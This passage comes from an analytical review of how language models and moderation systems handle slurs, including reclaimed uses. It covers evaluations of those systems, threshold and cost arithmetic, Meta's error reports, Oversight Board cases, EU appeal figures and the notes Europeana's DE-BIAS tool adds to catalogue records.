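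The gain was also smaller on clear cases. Claude's recall rose from 0.83 to 0.90 on English tweets where all three annotators gave the same definite answer, so some of the improvement came from tweets on which annotators disagreed or were unsure. Unlike the term-free pipeline, the term-based one draws attention to a particular word, supplies a description and makes the model reason in steps. Nobody tested it with the word but without the description, so the effect of the description alone is unknown.

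Liartis and colleagues argue that overall scores understate the vocabulary's value, because large models already recognize common slurs and the vocabulary helps with rare or new terms. This is plausible, but they did not report results for rare terms separately.

The system also explains its flags, and the annotators rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Language | Content, large → small model | Fluency, large → small model |
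| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.24 → 3.92 | 4.66 → 4.59 |
| French | 4.45 → 4.40 | 4.65 → 4.66 |
| Greek | 3.35 → 3.19 | 4.12 → 4.04 |

Raters most often complained that the English and Greek explanations included irrelevant information and that the French ones were too long. Explanations for mistaken flags scored lower on content but often still read well, so they could convince a moderator that a false positive was correct. The published ratings cover only the full system, so they do not show whether the vocabulary improved the explanations.

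### General definitions of reclamation

Chance and Chang tested whether definitions help with reclaimed slurs, where false positives are a particular concern. They used the 300 posts that members of the targeted groups had labelled for Chance and colleagues' earlier study. They compared Perspective with four moderation systems and the general-purpose model they paired with each.

| Moderation system | General-purpose model |
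| --- | --- |
| Omni-Moderation | GPT-4o |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 9B |
| WildGuard | WildChat |

Agreement with the annotators' majority label was low, from −0.10 to 0.30. Moderation systems were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose models. WildGuard, designed mainly for chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use.

In their basic prompt, Chance and Chang asked whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory, without defining either term. In a second prompt, they defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity by members of the community, and derogatory use as disparagement. For ShieldGemma, they instead added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. They could not test LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard this way because the output of these models does not vary with the prompt.

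The definitions raised F1 for reclaimed uses in GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and lowered it in Llama 3 and WildChat. GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation share a base model, so their gains are not fully independent evidence. Gemma 2 corrected more errors than it introduced for all three slurs, while most of the labels that Llama 3 and WildChat changed had been correct.

The added statement raised ShieldGemma's F1 from 0.45 to 0.64 and lowered its violation scores by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a post whose score drops by 0.13 escapes a flag only if it previously scored between 0.50 and 0.63. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because raising the threshold to about 0.6 would spare many of the same posts without any definition, though it would also miss more derogatory posts.

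The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that the statement slightly separated reclaimed from derogatory uses, but this did not hold for every slur. For the n-word, the drops were nearly equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word, scores fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02).

F1 also rewards leniency on this collection, because about 59% of the posts count as reclaimed. A program that labelled every post "reclaimed" would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, which gives

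F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74.

That is higher than ShieldGemma's score with the added statement. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with definitions, were more accurate than this program.

The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. The models copied terms such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion" from the prompt into their explanations. "Reclamatory" became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory, although it had not been prominent without the definitions. An explanation that repeats a definition is therefore poor evidence that the model applied it correctly.

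The second prompt also asked models to identify how each slur was used, such as in a quotation or as counterspeech, and defined the eight categories. Gemma 2's accuracy on this task rose from 25% to 41%, but WildChat's fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. WildChat put posts into only three of the categories, regardless of their content.

### Reasons for caution about the negative results

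Besides giving definitions, the second prompt told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the slur. The annotators had made the same assumption, but the basic prompt did not mention it. Some or all of the gains could come from that instruction.

The annotators' low agreement also limits how well any system can score. Suppose two annotators' answers correlate at *r*, and the reference is the average answer of *n* annotators. One more annotator from the same community would correlate with that average at

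*r* √( *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ),

and a system that knew exactly how the community leans on each post would reach

√( *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ).

With *n* = 6 and *r* = 0.10, which is within the range of the annotators' agreement on the type of reclamation, the expected agreement is 0.20 for a typical community member and 0.63 for the best possible system. Reducing the answers to a majority label would usually lower both figures. A system with an agreement of 0.30 may therefore do as well as a typical community member, though it falls well short of the best possible system. Differences in annotator agreement might also partly explain why the systems did best on the b-word, whose annotators agreed most.

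Some labels were also wrong for the task. Chance and Chang counted a post as derogatory if most annotators found no reclamation in it. But a post that uses the f-slur to mean a cigarette is neither reclaimed nor derogatory, so no answer available to the model was correct.

These results also come from 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2), and newer models may follow definitions better. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4 on posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave the models either a short policy, which named and briefly described the forbidden categories, or a full policy of about 3,000 words, which added the reasons for the policy, detailed rules and exceptions. On 1,000 random posts, the full policy roughly halved the share that models flagged and raised F1 by up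 to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the harmful posts, and 55% of its flags were correct.

This is the best evidence that a written policy can reduce false positives in current models, but little of it concerns slurs. Many of the rules deal with sexual or violent images, and, judging from the scores, the random sample contained only about 24 harmful posts. Wang and Song's September 2026 test was less encouraging, because newer models could still miss hateful statements about women even when given a definition that names sex as a protected characteristic.

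Majumdar and colleagues also found that moderation models did worse than the general-purpose models they were built from. On 1,000 harmless posts from verified organisations, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% under its own policy and 4.5% under Bluesky's, while the general-purpose model it was built from flagged 2.0%. Shieldstral was trained to apply a supplied policy, but it flagged 34% of the random posts, and only 7% of those flags were correct.

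A description of a particular slur can include details that a general definition of reclamation lacks, such as who has reclaimed the slur, how they use it and what else the word can mean. Looking up one entry also means the model doesn't have to search a long policy. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models follow supplied rules, gpt-oss-safeguard does much better when it receives the relevant rule instead of the whole policy. Chance and Chang's results therefore don't show that term descriptions would fail. But neither kind of text identifies the speaker. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues more broadly that moderation depends on context, time and intention, which rules in a prompt do not supply.

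### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out which of these explanations is right, researchers could give the same passages to the same models under four conditions:

1. The prompt names the term and asks whether its use is derogatory.
2. It adds a general definition of derogatory and harmless use.
3. It adds the curated description of the term instead.
4. It adds the description of a different term, of similar length.

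The fourth condition, a mismatched description, serves the same purpose as the swapped definitions in Mohammadi and colleagues' study. If it helps as much as the right description, the model is responding to the longer prompt rather than the information in it. All other instructions, including any to reason in steps, would have to stay the same. In half of the runs in each condition, the prompt would also include whether the author belongs to the targeted group.

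The passages should include common and rare terms, each used as an insult, in a quotation, in a reclaimed sense and with an unrelated meaning. Several annotators would label every passage and could answer "neither". Researchers would report the false-positive rate and recall separately, and each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| The models were too old | Descriptions reduce false positives in current models but not in those of 2024 |
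| The labels were too unreliable | Descriptions help on passages where annotators agree, but not on disputed ones |
| The definitions were too general | The term's own description helps more than the general definition or the mismatched description |
| Definitions only make models more lenient | The gain disappears when thresholds are set so that every condition has the same recall |
| The missing information is about the speaker | Stating the author's identity helps with reclaimed slurs more than any description does |

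More than one of these could be true. The experiment would also need far more than 300 posts. If each condition used different passages, it would need about 1,350 harmless passages per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false-positive rate from 10% to 7% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same passages in every condition would reduce that number, because each passage could be compared with itself.

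## What happens to a flagged text

The harm from a false positive and the benefit of a correct flag both depend on what the operator does with the flagged text.

| Action | If the text is harmless | If the text is abusive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | Readers lose the text, and the writer may get a strike against their account | Nobody else sees it |
| Reduced reach | Fewer people see it, and the writer may never find out | Fewer people see it |
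| Human review | A moderator spends time on it and may repeat the mistake | A moderator can remove it |
| Warning before posting | The writer has to stop and reconsider | The writer may reword or drop it |
| Explanatory note | Readers see an irrelevant explanation | Readers see the text with an explanation |

### The best threshold depends on the action

Suppose a site receives a million posts, 10,000 of them hateful, and its operator can set the detector to one of three thresholds. These figures are invented.

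| Threshold | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49,500 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 9,900 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 990 | 5,000 |

We can compare the thresholds by assigning penalty points to each error. A false positive gets 10 points if the site removes the post, 1 if a moderator reviews it and 0.1 if the site adds a note. A missed hateful post gets 10 points if the site would have removed it or sent it to a moderator, assuming that moderators always decide correctly. It gets only 4 if the site would have added a note, because a note prevents less of the harm. The table shows the total points for both errors.

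| Action | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 | Best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | 500,000 | 119,000 | 59,900 | 0.9 |
| Human review | 54,500 | 29,900 | 50,990 | 0.7 |
| Note | 6,950 | 8,990 | 20,099 | 0.5 |

The detector makes the same errors in every row, but each action has a different best threshold. The totals don't show which action is best, because they leave out the harm a hateful post still does with a note beside it.

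If a share *p* of a group of posts is hateful, flagging the group is worthwhile when *p* × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false positive), or

*p* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss).

Removal is justified if at least 50% of the flagged posts are hateful, review if at least 9% are, and a note if at least 2.4% are. Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 flags another 11,910 posts, of which 25% are hateful, enough to justify review but not removal. Lowering it again to 0.5 adds 41,100 posts, of which 3.6% are hateful, enough to justify only a note.

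People who agree about a detector's error rates can still disagree about how much harm each kind of error does. Someone who thinks a missed hateful post does ten times as much harm as a wrongful removal would assign the missed post 100 points, and the best threshold for removal would then fall from 0.9 to 0.7.

### Meta's count of its own mistakes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and estimates that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. The estimate covers all of Meta's policies but leaves out its actions against large spam attacks.

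Meta then switched off some automated systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before removing content. It reports that mistakes in the United States halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and had fallen by more than 75% by the time of its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, argues that this fall is partly a by-product of enforcing the rules less. The arithmetic supports the objection, because

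number of mistakes = number of actions × (1 − precision).

If Meta took half as many actions with the same precision, it would make half as many mistakes without judging content any better. Meta did take fewer actions in a range of policy areas that quarter. It also reported small increases in bullying and in violent content on Facebook, and attributed the rise in violent content partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

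Precision is a better measure here because a change in the number of actions doesn't by itself raise or lower it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide precision figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta reports that in the next quarter a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers estimate precision by relabelling a sample of the content Meta has acted on, using Meta's policies. A removal therefore counts as correct if the second reviewer agrees with it. If neither reviewer recognises a reclaimed slur, the precision estimate doesn't reflect the mistake.

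The overall figure also says little about hate speech. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose that 95% of removals are for spam, with a precision of 92%, and the other 5% are for hate speech, with a precision of only 60%. Overall precision would still be

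0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 90%.

Meta calculates precision separately for different kinds of violation where it has enough samples, so it may well have a figure for hate speech. In 2024 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts, asked Meta to publish accuracy figures for its hate speech enforcement that could be compared across languages. By June 2026 Meta had not shared the data.

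### Reclaimed slurs before the Oversight Board

The Board selects a small number of appeals, so its cases can show how mistakes happen but not how often. Meta's rules allow people to use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way, or to quote one to condemn it, if their intention is clear.

The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture. The account had posted pictures of words that people use against effeminate men, and its caption gave the aim as reclaiming the power of "such hurtful terms". Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post in turn. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it after an appeal, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld that removal. Meta put it back because an employee happened to notice the case and sent it to an internal team. Meta could not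 explain the errors because it doesn't require moderators to record their reasons.

Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard than the cost example assumed, especially when moderators lack context. The Oversight Board's 2025 decision *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* concerns a poem posted across eight images, one of which contained two slurs. Nobody had reported the post, but Meta's software sent that image to a moderator, who could not see the other seven. The moderator removed it, and the writer received a strike.

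The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* describes a similar failure in Brazil. Meta removed one image from a set of nine although that image contained no slur. The slur was in two of the others, and the writer had used it with pride.

The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, from December 2025, describes an error caused by a keyword list. In January 2024 Meta had listed a word as an insult to Kikuyu people, but Kenyans were also using it for anyone who follows a politician blindly. In February 2025 Meta's software removed a comment containing the word before a moderator had seen it, and a moderator then rejected the user's appeal. Meta took the word off its list and restored the comment in July, five months after the user posted it. A political comment may be of little use by then, so a successful appeal doesn't undo all the harm of a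 mistaken removal.

The Board recommended warning people before they post something that may break the hate speech rules, so that they can change it. Meta (2025) has said it will implement this fully. A warning would have spared the Kenyan user a strike, but it would still have pressed them to reword a legitimate comment.

The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) shows that these errors continue. It covers five posts that Meta had removed, only one of them in English. In one, a drag performer in Greece described herself with a local equivalent of the f-slur. In another, a video from India told the story of a 19th-century revolutionary whose caste name is also a slur. Meta restored all five only after the Board asked about them.

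### Abuse left standing

Slurs can still hurt people when the speaker means well. People the Board consulted in the Arabic case pointed out that some audiences may still hear a reclaimed word as an insult. The more common worry is that a platform trying to avoid wrongful removals will leave deliberate abuse in place.

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) gives two examples from May 2025. A video about young Brazilian footballers used a monkey emoji to refer to Black players. More than 22,000 people saw the video, and 12 reported it. In Ireland, somebody commented on an anti-racism video that they looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with people represented by monkey emojis, and 62 people reported the comment. Meta's classifier classified the video as harmless and could not identify the language of the comment, which was English. Moderators left both up on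 appeal, and Meta removed them only after the Board chose the cases.

Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritize explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. That risk is real for posts with the monkey emoji. When the Board looked at popular ones, most showed monkeys or jokes. Among those about Black people, some were racist, some condemned racism, and others seemed to come from Black users joking about themselves. A rule that removed them all would also remove posts by some of the people it was meant to protect.

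Since January 2025 Meta has also mostly waited for reports from users and partner organisations before removing hate speech, except in places such as countries in crisis. It has added language models to double-check content, mainly content that another system has already marked for removal. In those cases the models can remove flags but not add them, like the language model in the museum tool.

Campaigners disagree about the change. EFF (2025), an American digital-rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging causes mistakes and mentioned reports that some of these had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. But it criticised the new rules, which no longer forbid comparing people to filth because of a characteristic such as race. The Center for Countering Digital Hate warns in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate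 speech.

When Meta changes its rules, it also changes which posts count as violations in its figures. Leaving up a post that the new rules allow cannot raise the measured prevalence of violations, however much the post hurts the people it describes.

### Appeals and complaints in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision to delete a post, reduce its reach or suspend an account. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and platforms have reversed about 50 million of them (30%).

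This figure is a share of appeals rather than of all decisions, and it covers every kind of rule. People are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong, so the error rate across all decisions is probably lower than 30%. On the other hand, many people with a good case never appeal. The European Commission provisionally concluded that Facebook and Instagram don't let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

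Users who are unhappy with a platform's answer can go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about six platforms, including over content they removed or left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Davies (2026) reports that it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and found that platforms had wrongly left hate speech online in 70% of 1,400 cases. These cases come from people who chose to complain, so they don't show what share of all hate speech platforms miss.

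Anti-hate organisations have measured how much of the content they report gets removed. According to INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), TikTok removed about 62%, Facebook 60%, Instagram 39% and YouTube 27%. The organisations chose what to report, and a platform with a narrower definition of hate speech would dispute some of their choices.

Platforms may remove too much harmless text, as the appeals suggest, and also leave up too much harmful text, as the complaints suggest. Raising the threshold for flagging reduces the first error but increases the second. If a detector can't distinguish a reclaimed slur from an insult, it will make many errors of both kinds at any threshold.

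### Notes beside museum records

The heritage platform Europeana keeps flagged words in its catalogue records. When the DE-BIAS tool flags a term as contentious, the record's page can highlight it and show the explanation from the tool's vocabulary. Europeana can do this for new records and for the 7.9 million older ones, which have more than 77,000 annotations.

The communities who helped write the vocabulary generally, though not unconditionally, preferred explaining terms to replacing or masking them. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues report that participants wanted to keep the historical record accurate, acknowledge past discrimination and recognise the resilience of people who resisted it. Taes, Truyen and colleagues (2024) report in *D5.2 Recommendations to represent diversity in metadata* that participants also wanted the context to make clear that cataloguers knew the language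 was outdated. Taes and colleagues add that readers can only see how common distorted descriptions are if institutions leave them visible.

If a record keeps an old term, someone who searches for the modern word may not find the object. The DE-BIAS project considered adding modern alternatives to the records but didn't, because the right alternative depends on the context. Herlt and Rose (2025), in *DE-BIAS project supports more inclusive and diverse cultural heritage*, call the tool a starting point and let each institution decide what to do about a term.

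These reasons apply to records that people keep as evidence of the past, but they apply poorly to a comment that insults a living person, who would still have to read the insult with the note attached.

A false note does much less damage than a wrongful removal. If a photograph of a bicycle race carries an explanation of racial hierarchies, readers may be puzzled, but they can still see the photograph and its description. However, if the tool's precision on its test set (87%) held for the published records, about 10,000 of the 77,000 notes would be wrong.

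Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues warn that false flags erode trust and trivialise the real problems. If they are right, each false note also makes the correct ones less valuable, and a low threshold becomes harder to justify. In the cost example, doubling the penalty for a needless note from 0.1 to 0.2 points raises the best threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.

The warning is plausible, but the researchers tested only the tool's precision and speed, not how readers respond to its notes. A follow-up study, *Mapping gaps*, is developing a dashboard for a different use, which would help institutions find problems in their catalogues. To test the warning, Europeana could show groups of readers the same records with no false notes, a few or many, and measure whether they still open and believe the correct notes. It could also include a group that sees no notes, to test whether an explanation changes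 how people understand the word.
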